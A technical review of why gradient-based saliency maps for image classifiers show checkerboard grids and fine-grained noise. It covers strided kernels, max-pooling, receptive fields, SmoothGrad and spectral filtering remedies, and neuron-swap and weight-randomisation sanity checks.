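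A 1 by 1 kernel at stride 2 is the extreme case, because it uses only one position in each 2 by 2 block and passes no gradient to the other three. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, point out that the widely used classifiers ResNet34 and ResNet50 contain such layers. In ResNets, these kernels sit on shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, so in a complete network the skipped positions still receive gradient through the 3 by 3 kernels on the main path.

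The same paper reconstructs photographs from a network's activations and uses a second network to score the results. Reconstructions by gradient descent scored relatively better if the second network also had strided downsampling. This is a concern for evaluations in general, because a network that is largely insensitive to certain positions detects errors there poorly.

The copies carry both positive and negative weights, so a pixel's count does not directly give its score in the map. If weights and signals are like independent random numbers with mean zero, the variance of a pixel's score is proportional to its count, and the score's typical size is proportional to the square root of the count. At stride 2, typical scores at the best-covered pixels would be about twice as large as at the worst-covered ones for a 3 by 3 kernel, and about a third larger for a 7 by 7 kernel.

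Several strided layers can compound the effect. With two layers of kernel size 3 and stride 2, and all weights equal to 1, the totals along a row repeat as 3, 2, 3, 1. The largest total is three times the smallest along a row and nine times the smallest across the image, and the pattern repeats every four pixels. A layer with stride 1 dampens the grid. For example, summing three neighbours turns 2, 1, 2, 1 into 4, 5, 4, 5.

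Odena and colleagues also saw the pattern in gradients. They trained an image generator using gradients from a second network, the discriminator. When the discriminator's first layer had stride 2, the generated images showed a strong pattern with a period of two pixels. The pattern was very mild when that layer was an ordinary convolution.

### Even coverage with unequal weights

A stride that divides the kernel size does not guarantee a smooth map. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give an example with a 16 by 16 image of ones and a 2 by 2 kernel at stride 2. The kernel has the weights 1 and 1 in its top row and 1 and −1 in its bottom row. It covers the image in 64 positions without overlap, so the gradient of the summed output is the kernel repeated across the image. The gradient is −1 at the bottom right pixel of each block (64 pixels) and 1 at the other 192.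 At stride 1, every pixel away from the border would receive all four weights, which sum to 2, and the pattern would disappear.

Kinoshita and Kiya (2020) state in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs* that a transposed convolution with stride s avoids the checkerboard if and only if its kernel can be written as an s by s block of ones convolved with some other kernel. In one dimension at stride 2, this means that the weights in odd positions have the same sum as those in even positions. With the kernel (1, 2, 1), half of the pixels receive two weights (1 + 1) and the other half receive one (2), so the kernel meets the condition despite its uneven coverage. The kernel (1, −1) covers the pixels evenly but fails because its two weights differ.

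Making the kernel size divisible by the stride is therefore only a rule of thumb. It works fairly well because uneven coverage produces a grid unless the weights balance it exactly, and networks rarely learn such weights. Odena and colleagues found that generators with even coverage often learn kernels that cause similar but milder patterns. A 2 by 2 kernel at stride 2 satisfies the condition only if all four weights are equal, in which case it computes a scaled average.

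### Max-pooling

Max-pooling produces a less regular pattern. It passes the signal back only to the position of the maximum in each window, whereas average pooling spreads the signal evenly. The positions of the maxima depend on the image, so they need not form a fixed grid. But they are set during the forward pass, so for a given image they are the same whichever class is being explained.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, compared max-pooling and average pooling in ResNet50. Gradients showed a clear checkerboard with max-pooling and a weaker one with average pooling. Fine-grained variation jumped at each max-pooling layer between blocks, even in an untrained network, so learned features cannot be the main cause. They found similar results in VGG-16. Replacing the pooling layers also changes the forward pass, which complicates the comparison, but the result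 in the untrained network also supports max-pooling as the source of the pattern.

### Is the grid an error?

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, argue that the checkerboard reflects how the network works, rather than being noise that covers up the real explanation. For trained ResNets and their variants, they averaged the positive pixel gradients of the output over many images. Because objects appear in different places, averaging blurs their marks but preserves any fixed pattern. The averages showed a checkerboard in which some pixels, which they call "partially dead", were much weaker than their immediate neighbours.

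Researchers traced the checkerboard pattern to odd-sized kernels at stride 2. To test this, they added a row and a column of zeros to each kernel, so that a 7 by 7 kernel became 8 by 8, and kept the stride the same. After they fine-tuned the networks on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, the pattern disappeared.

Padding a kernel with zeros does not by itself change what the convolution computes, or its gradient. Right after the padding, the same number of kernel copies nominally covers each pixel, but the grid pattern is still there. It can disappear only after fine-tuning has changed the weights, so counting the copies that cover each pixel is again not enough to predict the pattern.

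Kim and colleagues also trained networks to tell whether a small square placed at random in a photograph was black or red. Three large networks trained from scratch needed 22 to 28 epochs (passes through the training data) on average to exceed 90% accuracy, compared with 9 to 14 when their kernels were padded. The extra weights in the padded kernels might have helped, but the result still suggests that the unevenness affects the network's behaviour as well as the picture.

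A gradient map with a checkerboard pattern can accurately record the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel. Reading its strong pixels as evidence of the object would still be wrong, because part of their strength comes from their position on the grid. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation space their kernel copies the same way, so their maps can also show a grid, but their scores are not true sensitivities.

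Removing the grid from the network has mixed effects on accuracy. Kernel padding lowered the accuracy of the three large networks on Caltech-101 by about one percentage point. Kinoshita and Kiya instead inserted a fixed layer with a block of equal weights before each strided convolution, and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.2% to 86.2% for ResNet-18 and from 85.2% to 86.3% for ResNet-101. They trained without data augmentation, so the extra smoothing may have helped for reasons unrelated to the grid.

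### Removing the grid from the map

Herdt and colleagues tried three ways of removing the grid from the maps of an already trained network.

- Backward averaging shifts the signal that leaves a strided layer by zero or one position in each direction and averages the four versions. In the 16 by 16 example, every pixel then gets (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The network itself stays the same.
- Forward averaging runs the strided layer on four shifted inputs and averages the outputs, which changes the network's predictions.
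- Bilinear replacement swaps the strided layer for two new 3 by 3 convolutions at stride 1, with a smooth downsampling step between them. The new layers learn to reproduce the old layer's output while the rest of the network stays frozen.

Most of the study's maps were computed in hidden layers and enlarged to the size of the image, so the network's first strided layer was left unchanged. In the ResNet34 examples, the hidden-layer maps had a strong checkerboard pattern, but the pixel-level maps looked smooth even without a remedy. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about pixel attribution maps.

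Two common scores, deletion and insertion, measure the quality of the maps. Deletion greys out the highest-ranked pixels first and records how fast the class probability falls, with a faster fall giving a lower, better score. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better. The changes below are relative to the original network and are averaged over three ImageNet networks, using DeepLIFT maps in hidden layers. The noise column also includes a pathology network and measures total variation, the differences between neighbouring scores within a map.

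| Remedy | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Reduction in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward averaging | +0.84% | +16.2% | 13.9% |
| Forward averaging | −7.02% | +44.2% | 17.2% |
| Bilinear replacement | +2.14% | +11.8% | 10.5% |

All three remedies made the maps smoother but worsened the deletion results. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies on fewer pixels because of its strides, while the bilinear version relies on pixels more evenly. If so, deleting a few pixels affects the bilinear version less, regardless of the map's quality. This can't explain the result for backward averaging, which leaves the predictions unchanged. In that case, the grid probably contained some information about which positions the network depends on, and averaging removed it.

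The pathology results are less complete. On Camelyon16, a set of lymph-node scans used for tumour detection, the best insertion score was 0.775, against 0.625 for Grad-CAM. The best score came from applying integrated gradients (a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image) to a hidden layer of the original network. For gradient maps, the remedies reduced noise by 17% to 29% on Camelyon16, more than on any ImageNet network. Herdt and colleagues also measured noise and changes in prediction on a second, in-house set of tissue scans, but not insertion or deletion. In an example from that set, individual cell nuclei were visible in the map from the bilinear version. Such a map looks useful to a pathologist, but it may not accurately show what the network relied on.

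The remedies also differ in which network the map explains. Forward averaging lowered ResNet34's ImageNet accuracy from 73.3% to 53.3%, so its maps explain a considerably worse classifier. Bilinear replacement lowered accuracy only to 73.1% and changed the class probabilities by a total of 0.095 on average. However, two networks can give nearly the same answers while using different pixels, and Herdt and colleagues propose this as the reason for the worse deletion score. Backward averaging leaves the network unchanged but does not compute its true gradient.

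They recommend trying backward averaging first and training a bilinear version if the maps are useful. That is sensible for exploring a network, but anyone making claims about which pixels the original network used should also report the unsmoothed map.

### How far a kernel reaches

Kernel size also affects how widely a unit's gradient spreads over the image. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines the effective receptive field as the part of the image with a non-negligible effect on the unit, measured by the gradient. It is usually much smaller than the full, or theoretical, receptive field.

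Four layers with the kernel (1, 1) at stride 1 show why. A unit at the top has a theoretical receptive field of five pixels, and its gradient at those pixels is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Each number counts the paths from the pixel to the unit, and the central pixel has the most. With more layers, the numbers approach a Gaussian curve. For n layers with equal weights and kernel size k, the curve has a standard deviation of

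√(n(k² − 1)/12),

while the theoretical receptive field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide.

| Kernel | Layers | Theoretical width | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 10 | 21 | 2.6 |
| 3 × 3 | 40 | 81 | 5.2 |
| 7 × 7 | 10 | 61 | 6.3 |
| 31 × 31 | 10 | 301 | 28.3 |

The spread grows almost in proportion to the kernel size, but quadrupling the number of layers only doubles it. By this formula, ten layers of 7 by 7 kernels have the same spread as sixty layers of 3 by 3 kernels.

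With random weights, the average gradient is zero, but its variance has the same bell shape. The bell is therefore a filter-level pattern that exists before training. For networks with ReLUs, the derivation assumes that which units are active doesn't depend on the weights, which is only roughly true. In simulations, Luo and colleagues found that the spread grew as depth to the power of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

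Real networks depart from the formula. Strides widen the effective receptive field and shortcuts narrow it. Training can also widen it, as in a network that labels street scenes, where the diameter grew from 100 to almost 150 pixels, out of a theoretical 505. Kim and colleagues found that the effective receptive field did not grow with depth in the larger ResNets. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have theoretical receptive fields of 427, 971 and 1,451 pixels, but the measured horizontal standard deviations were 65, 60 and 61.

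The bell shape is easy to see in a map that explains a single unit. A logit usually depends on units all over the image, so many bells overlap, and their spread probably appears as blurred edges around the evidence. This spread also determines how far a local change to the image can affect the feature maps, which matters in perturbation experiments.

### Networks with large kernels

Since 2022, several convolutional networks have used much larger kernels to compete with vision transformers. ConvNeXt uses 7 by 7 kernels in all its main blocks, RepLKNet uses kernels of up to 31 by 31, and SLaK goes beyond 51 by 51 by combining long, narrow kernels.

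Larger kernels clearly help to widen the effective receptive field, but kernel size alone does not determine how modern designs rank. According to the formula, SLaK should have the largest effective receptive field, but *CAM Back Again* (Yasuki and Taki, 2024) found that RepLKNet's was often larger, and that some versions of ConvNeXt also exceeded some versions of SLaK. All three generally had much larger effective receptive fields than ResNet.

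The shape of the kernels can remain visible after averaging over many images. SLaK's effective receptive field is somewhat cross-shaped, like its combination of horizontal and vertical kernels. Kirchmeyer and Deng (2023), in *Convolutional Networks with Oriented 1D Kernels*, replaced ConvNeXt's square kernels with lines of up to 31 weights at various angles. This widened the effective receptive field but also stretched it horizontally and vertically, and the stretching remained after averaging over 1,000 photographs.

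These measurements use pixel contributions, but to a unit at the centre of the last feature map. To study whole objects, Yasuki and Taki used class activation maps, which are not pixel gradients. A class activation map resembles Grad-CAM but weights the last feature maps by the readout weights of the class. Computing it requires no backward pass through the kernels, so strides cannot create a checkerboard pattern in the map that way.

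On photographs of birds, the class activation maps of ConvNeXt and RepLKNet tended to cover the whole bird, while those of SLaK covered only parts of it. Since SLaK has the largest kernels and ConvNeXt the smallest, kernel size is unlikely to be the main cause. The networks' feature maps already responded differently before training, so Yasuki and Taki attributed the difference to the architecture as a whole. Boxes drawn from RepLKNet's maps located 91% of the birds correctly, which is impressive for a network trained only on class labels, but this result doesn't measure the texture of its gradient maps.

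ConvNeXt provides some evidence about pixel gradients. Muzellec and colleagues report that, for both ConvNeXt and ResNet50, maps from gradient-based methods contain more fine-grained variation than maps from methods that only alter the input and observe the output. ConvNeXt has no max-pooling between its stages. As Kirchmeyer and Deng describe, it shrinks the image with a 4 by 4 kernel at stride 4 and later with 2 by 2 kernels at stride 2, which cover every position exactly once. Neither max-pooling nor uneven overlap in these layers can therefore explain the variation in ConvNeXt's maps. Unequal weights within the kernels could explain it, as in the 16 by 16 example, but this is an inference from the architecture.

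ConvNeXt's 7 by 7 kernels run at stride 1, where kernels of any size cover the input evenly. Enlarging them extends their reach without creating the uneven overlap that a large kernel can cause in a strided first layer.

### Separating the effects of kernel size

Changing a kernel's size can change how much its copies overlap, how far they reach and what texture they leave in the map. The evidence is strongest for overlap, because the overlap counts follow from arithmetic and Kim and colleagues changed kernel sizes at a fixed stride in their padding experiment. That experiment comes closest to varying the kernel alone, although they also enlarged a pooling window and had to fine-tune the networks.

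Luo and colleagues derived mathematically how kernel size affects reach, but their experiments on different kinds of weights and activation functions kept the kernel at 3 by 3. The comparisons between ConvNeXt, RepLKNet and SLaK vary much of the architecture and training along with the kernel size, so they check the formula's practical value but do not test its dependence on the kernel size k.

The effect of kernel size on texture is inferred from the algebra. Each copy of an 11 by 11 kernel can add several stripes of an edge pattern to the map, while a 3 by 3 kernel has room for little more than one. The theory of random filters also suggests that larger filters need more copies to average out. The closest experiment is by Zeiler and Fergus, who noticed aliasing, a false pattern caused by coarse sampling, in DeconvNet pictures of the second layer of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet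 competition. They attributed it to the stride of 4 in the network's first layer. After they reduced the stride to 2 and the kernel from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7, the pictures were cleaner and classification improved. Because they changed both at once, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the smaller kernel.

Even changing only the kernel size, from 7 to 8 at stride 2, would not separate the effects of texture and overlap. Comparing first-layer kernels of 6 by 6 and 8 by 8 would be more informative, because both cover the input evenly at that stride and, in a deep network, the two extra pixels add little to the receptive field.

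## High-frequency noise in gradients and the effect of smoothing

Gradient maps also look grainy, because neighbouring pixels get very different scores for no visible reason. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations. The scattered high-scoring pixels might be central to the network's decision, or the derivatives might fluctuate in a way that means little.

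### Why differentiation amplifies fine detail

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across an image. The outline of a cat consists mostly of low frequencies, with only a few changes from light to dark across the image. In a row of 224 pixels that alternate between black and white, the pattern repeats 112 times, which is the highest frequency the row can hold. The grain in a gradient map is also high-frequency.

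A second kind of frequency concerns a single pixel. If one pixel goes gradually from black to white while the others stay fixed, the logit may rise smoothly or go up and down many times on the way. The derivative amplifies these small ups and downs, as a function with one input shows:

f(x) = sin x + 0.01 · sin 100x

The slow component has amplitude 1 and frequency 1, and the fine component has amplitude 0.01 and frequency 100. The fine component would hardly be visible on a graph of f. The derivative is

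f′(x) = cos x + cos 100x

Differentiating a sine multiplies its amplitude by its frequency. In sin(x) + 0.01 sin(100x), the fast component has an amplitude of only 0.01, but in the derivative its amplitude is 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as the slow component's. Near x = 0, the slow component has a slope of about 1, but the full derivative falls from 2 to 0 when x moves by only about 0.03.

SmoothGrad's averaging multiplies a component of frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise.

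| Component | Amplitude in f | Amplitude in f′ | Factor at σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (ω = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.9998 |
| Fine (ω = 100) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.135 |

These factors hold for an average over infinitely many samples. With the usual 50 samples, the result also has a random error of about 0.1, which is nearly as large as the remaining fine component. Averaging more samples would reduce this error, but adding more noise would not.

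Smilkov and colleagues observed similar fluctuations in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They gradually changed a photograph's pixel values by a tiny amount in a random direction. The first and last images looked identical, and the network classified every image in between correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably along the way. They concluded that a local average of the derivatives is more meaningful than the derivative at a single point.

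*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. It writes the method as the gradient plus higher-order derivatives weighted by powers of σ. In the example above, the two descriptions agree, because the series for the fine component (1 − 2 + 2 − 1.33 + …) sums to 0.135. The series fails for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. Their higher derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the series would imply that SmoothGrad changes nothing.

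### Gradients and noise as filters

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) generalise this analysis in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. They break the network's output down into waves that vary with each pixel's value, not with position in the image.

The paper's first theorem is that averaging over a perturbed input acts as a low-pass filter. For any positive threshold, there is a frequency above which the averaging multiplies every wave by less than that threshold. The proof uses the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma, which says that the Fourier transform of an integrable function goes to zero at high frequencies. The paper states the theorem for any perturbation, but the lemma applies only if the perturbation has a probability density. A perturbation that switches each pixel between its real value and a fixed baseline has no density, so high frequencies can pass through.

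Differentiation is a high-pass filter because it multiplies each wave by its frequency ω. SmoothGrad combines differentiation with Gaussian smoothing, which together multiply a wave by ω · exp(−σ²ω²/2), where σ is the noise level. This factor is largest at ω = 1/σ, so it peaks at a frequency of 50 when σ = 0.02 and at 10 when σ = 0.1. SmoothGrad maps made with different noise levels therefore show different frequency bands.

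As a result, the noise level can change which of two pixels ranks higher. Suppose the output varies with each pixel's value as a wave of amplitude 1, with frequency 1 for pixel A and 2 for pixel B. Their SmoothGrad scores, measured where both slopes are steepest, are as follows.

| σ | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The order reverses at about σ = 0.68, although the network has not changed.

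Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour offer a proof of such a reversal for SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that squares the derivatives before averaging them. They too assume two pixels with equal total contributions at different frequencies, but their formula smooths first and squares afterwards. The order matters because squares are never negative, so they cannot cancel when averaged. For a single sine wave, the average of the squared derivative approaches ω²/2 as the noise grows, whereas under their formula it falls to zero. The proof therefore does not work for the squared variant, but its conclusion holds for ordinary SmoothGrad, as the table shows. The paper's SmoothGrad-Squared maps for ResNet50 also look very different at different noise levels.

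A related result has been proved for integrated gradients, where the sign of a pixel's score can depend on how much of the path between the baseline and the image is averaged. For example, the average slope of sin x is positive from 0 to π/2 and negative from 0 to 3π/2. Both signs are correct because each describes the net change over its own interval. A negative score is therefore meaningful only relative to a particular baseline.

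### Choosing the noise level

Smilkov and colleagues (2017) chose the noise level by eye. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range looked best for Inception, but the ideal level varied from image to image, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Practice has changed little since. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses 5% to 20% noise and about 50 samples, based on its own visual comparison and the 2017 advice. A map's appearance is not evidence of its accuracy if researchers chose the noise level to make the map look right.

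Strong noise also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range. With 10% noise, this happens to a pixel at 90% of full brightness in about 16% of the samples, and to a white pixel in half of them. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports an out-of-range proportion of up to 12.62% for SmoothGrad and calls it the method's "inherent noise". This figure is a probability, so it does not measure how much the map changes.

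Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour propose two remedies. The first is to choose σ for each image or dataset to maximize the cosine similarity between the filter's frequency band and the network's spectrum. In practice, they sum the scores in the squared-gradient map, multiply the total by σ^2.5, and take the σ that gives the largest result. The second remedy, SpectralLens, averages squared-gradient maps over noise levels from zero to a maximum.

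They tested both on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives the deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared with chosen σ | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

Squaring the gradients helped in both networks. On ViT, it also raised the insertion score from 0.230 to 0.375, and choosing σ raised it further to 0.412. The paper concludes that its choice of σ makes maps consistent without hurting performance. That is wrong for deletion on ResNet50, where both changes did worse than the usual 10% noise.

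The rule for choosing σ also relies on the formula that fails for squared gradients. SpectralLens does not need the formula because it averages over noise levels, but averaging hides the differences between them. A companion map, ArgLens, reveals these differences by showing the noise level at which each pixel's score peaks. In one example, the animal's nose peaked at a higher noise level than the rest of its head, which the paper interprets as a sign that the nose is a more stable feature.

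### Filtering the map across the image

Muzellec and colleagues computed the Fourier transform of each explanation map, averaged the strength of each frequency over 1,000 images, and fitted a line to the result. A flatter line means the maps contain more fine detail. Gradient-based methods produced maps with more fine detail than methods that only alter the image, and Grad-CAM was in between.

Part of this difference comes from the methods themselves. Occlusion covers one patch at a time, and RISE covers the image with coarse random masks, so neither could produce pixel-level detail even if the network depended on single pixels. Their smooth maps are therefore weak evidence that gradient maps contain too much detail.

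The high frequencies come largely from max-pooling and strides, as do the checkerboards described earlier. In VGG-16, max-pooling added about the same amount of fine detail to the gradient at strides 2 and 4, and less at stride 1.

Their remedy, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before computing the map. For each network and method, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest faithfulness score (insertion minus deletion) on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,280 others. VarGrad, in the last row, scores each pixel by how much its derivative varies between noisy copies of the image.

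| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | −0.02 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |

The filter substantially improves the results on ResNet50, where SmoothGrad comes close to RISE, which scored 0.41 and took about 13 times as long to compute. But integrated gradients got worse on ConvNeXt, even though the search for a cut-off included the option of not filtering. A cut-off chosen on one set of images therefore does not always suit another.

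The size of the improvement also depends on the score. When the deletion and insertion tests replaced pixels with random noise instead of zeros, SmoothGrad improved only from 0.18 to 0.21, while the gradient map improved from 0.17 to 0.28. μFidelity, which removes random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the output with those pixels' attribution values, hardly changed. Muzellec and colleagues argue that μFidelity favours fine detail, since meaningless maps of scattered pixels scored 0.31 and meaningless blobs only 0.14. That is a good reason to distrust μFidelity, but without it the evidence for the filter comes mainly from the score used to tune it.

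### Is the fine detail noise?

Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the gradient's high frequencies carry useful information by using the gradient with and without them to predict the network's output after a small change to the image. Even after heavy filtering, the prediction error stayed close to that of the full gradient and was lower than that of a shuffled gradient or one set to zero. They conclude that the fine detail is uninformative and can be treated as noise.

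How much smoothing a gradient affects its predictions depends on which changes to the image one tests. The predicted change in output is each pixel's change times its derivative, summed over all pixels. If the image changes in broad patches of light and shade, the gradient's fine detail cancels out in the sum, so removing it makes little difference. But if the change has the same fine pattern as the gradient, removing that detail makes the prediction inaccurate. The fine detail in an exact gradient therefore reflects real sensitivity in the classifier, even if few natural changes to an image would reveal it.

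*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) provides better evidence that much of the detail is accidental. It compares gradient maps for the same test images from two ResNet50 networks trained on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. The overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map (the number of shared pixels divided by the number in at least one set) was 0.061, or about 57 shared pixels. Two random sets of 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would share about five. With SmoothGrad at 15% noise, the overlap doubled to 0.122, or about 109 shared pixels.

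Most of the strongest pixels therefore depend on which photographs the network was trained on. Someone who wants to know what distinguishes cats from dogs can reasonably call this noise, but each map may still be faithful to its own network, because equally accurate networks can rely on different pixels. Ye and Farnia therefore recommend less smoothing for finding out why a particular network made a mistake, and more for discovering general facts about the data. They also prove an upper bound, proportional to σ, on the distance between the smoothed map and the true gradient.

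The strongest evidence that fine detail reflects the network comes from changing the network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical convolutional networks with either ReLU or SoftPlus, a smooth version of ReLU. To keep the networks comparable, they stopped training when validation accuracy reached a set cap. They measured fine detail as the map's average spatial frequency, weighted by power. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, this was 0.390 for the ReLU network's gradient map and 0.202 for the SoftPlus network's. The explanation method was the same for both, so the difference comes from the networks.

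They also offer a theorem that connects the two kinds of frequency. In data such as images, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, the more sharply the network's output changes with pixel values, the more fine detail the map contains. The proof covers only a simplified model with one training image and one explained image, so the experiments are more convincing than the theorem.

VarGrad measures only how much each derivative fluctuates, yet on ResNet50 it scored 0.36, twice the gradient map's score. This suggests that derivatives fluctuate most in regions that matter to the network, even if their values at any one point are arbitrary. On ConvNeXt, however, VarGrad had the lowest score of all.

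In the one-input example, each view is correct for a different size of change. When x moves by 0.03, the fine component can change f by 0.02, almost as much as the slow component does. When x moves from 0 to 1, the slow component changes f by 0.84 and the fine component by at most 0.02. The fine detail thus describes how the network responds to tiny changes, but does little to explain why it classified an image as "cat" rather than "dog", because that usually depends on much larger differences between images.

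### What smoothing can and cannot repair

SmoothGrad removes variation that differs between noisy copies of the image. It can also partly correct a gradient that is zero because the output has levelled off. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 1.5 is 0. But with σ = 0.5, about 16% of the samples fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives a score of 0.16.

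SmoothGrad cannot remove a gradient pattern that is the same for every noisy copy of the input. In the earlier example of a 2 by 2 kernel at stride 2, the network is linear, so its gradient has the same grid for every input and averaging leaves the grid intact. Such patterns may explain why FORGrad still improved SmoothGrad so much on ResNet50. They would also fit a measurement by Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, in which SmoothGrad reduced the fine detail in a ResNet50 gradient only from 0.263 to 0.247.

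A low-pass filter across the image removes such a grid, but also real evidence of the same size, such as whiskers or fur texture. If the scores are signed, it can also erase coarse evidence. In the four-pixel example, one class had the gradient map (1, −1, −5, 5). Averaging each pair of pixels gives 0 and 0, which loses the difference between the left and right halves. Taking absolute values first gives 1 and 5, which preserves it. This cancellation seemed to matter little in ResNet50, since for the plain gradient map and SmoothGrad, filtering the gradient beforehand worked at least as well as filtering the finished map.

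Neither method can restore information that the backward pass has discarded. If guided backpropagation gives the same map for "cat" and "dog", the maps will still be identical after blurring. Muzellec and colleagues likewise found that methods insensitive to random changes in the network's weights remained so after filtering.

A SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over noisy copies of the image. Anyone using it to explain the original network should therefore state the noise level and show maps at several levels, including zero. Getting a map that is both smooth and exact requires training a smoother network, for example with SoftPlus or with noise added to the training images. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise in training also makes gradient maps cleaner. A map made this way explains the new network, so it only helps if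 that network is the one in use.

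## Experiments that change the class or randomise the weights

A map that explains the class "cat" should usually change when researchers compute it for "dog" instead. It should also change when they replace the weights the classifier uses to recognise cats with random numbers. Both tests use the same photograph, so any part of the map that doesn't change is unlikely to show evidence for the class.

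### Swapping the neuron

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi treat the backward pass as a function of two inputs. The first is the starting signal, which selects the neuron. The second is information from the forward pass, consisting of the pooling switches and the ReLU masks (which record which units were active). If the resulting picture describes the neuron, changing the starting signal should change the picture.

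They built eight backward passes by combining four treatments of the ReLU with two of max-pooling. At each ReLU, the pass applied the mask, dropped negative signals, did both or did neither. At each pooling layer, it returned the signal to either the position of the maximum or the centre of the window. The eight include the gradient map, DeconvNet and a combination with the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. On a photograph of a trilobite, object edges appeared only when the pass dropped negative signals. Applying the masks made the edges much sharper, while returning signals to the position of the maximum helped only slightly. Using both ReLU rules and returning signals to the centre of the window gave an arguably crisper picture than DeconvNet's.

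Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the swap on AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, using a photograph of a house. They kept the switches and masks fixed and started the backward pass in turn from the most active neuron, another neuron chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all neurons. The resulting pictures barely differed, especially when the pass started from the class scores. They concluded that the output depends mainly on the switches and masks. They compared the pictures by eye and gave no similarity scores.

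Surprisingly, they found this for the gradient map too. Nie and colleagues later measured large differences between gradient maps for different logits. Both findings can be right, because a map can keep its outline while its values change. In the four-pixel example, the gradient map is (1, −1, −1, 1) for the original class and (−1, 1, 1, −1) for a class with readout weights (−1, 1, 1). The two maps have opposite signs but the same magnitude at every pixel.

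The pictures covered different-sized areas at different layers because the size of the receptive field differed. A backward pass with random filters and no switches or masks covered a similar area. When Mahendran and Vedaldi amplified the faint values, marks filled a much larger area, so the apparent focus on one region was partly due to the architecture.

### What the switches and masks contain

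Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how much information about a photograph the switches and masks contain by training separate networks to reconstruct it from the classifier's output plus the masks, the switches, or both. Compared with the masks alone, reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches alone and 46% lower with both. Adding the masks to the switches lowered the error by 15%.

The switches therefore contain more information about the photograph, although the masks did more to sharpen the maps. The percentages show how much the two records could reveal to a trained network, which can learn to use whatever it receives. They do not show how much each record contributes to a map, because a backward pass follows a fixed rule.

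Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the information in switches and masks to phase in a Fourier transform. The transform splits a photograph into waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which fixes the wave's position. Replacing the amplitudes with random ones while keeping the phases leaves the edges recognisable. Switches and masks likewise record where features occurred but not how strongly, so the outlines still appear when a random starting signal supplies arbitrary strengths.

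The maps can nevertheless locate objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to start GrabCut, a standard program that separates an object from its background. They tested this on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. The table gives the overlap between the predicted and true object regions as a percentage of the area covered by either.

| Map | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
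| Gradient map | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| Combined ReLU rule | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| DeconvNet | 48.3 | 48.2 |

A fixed blob used in place of a map scored 46.3, so DeconvNet added little. The gradient and the combined rule came close to the 57.3 scored by a specialised system trained on location labels. The combined rule's sharper pictures brought no clear advantage. Only 215 of the 445 object categories were among the classes the networks had learned, so the maps often marked objects outside those classes. This supports the authors' view that such maps show whatever foreground object the network detects, regardless of the neuron chosen.

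### Replacing the learned weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the network instead of the starting signal. In "cascading" randomisation, they replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer from the top down, until all the weights were random. In "independent" randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others. After each step, they compared the new map with the original.

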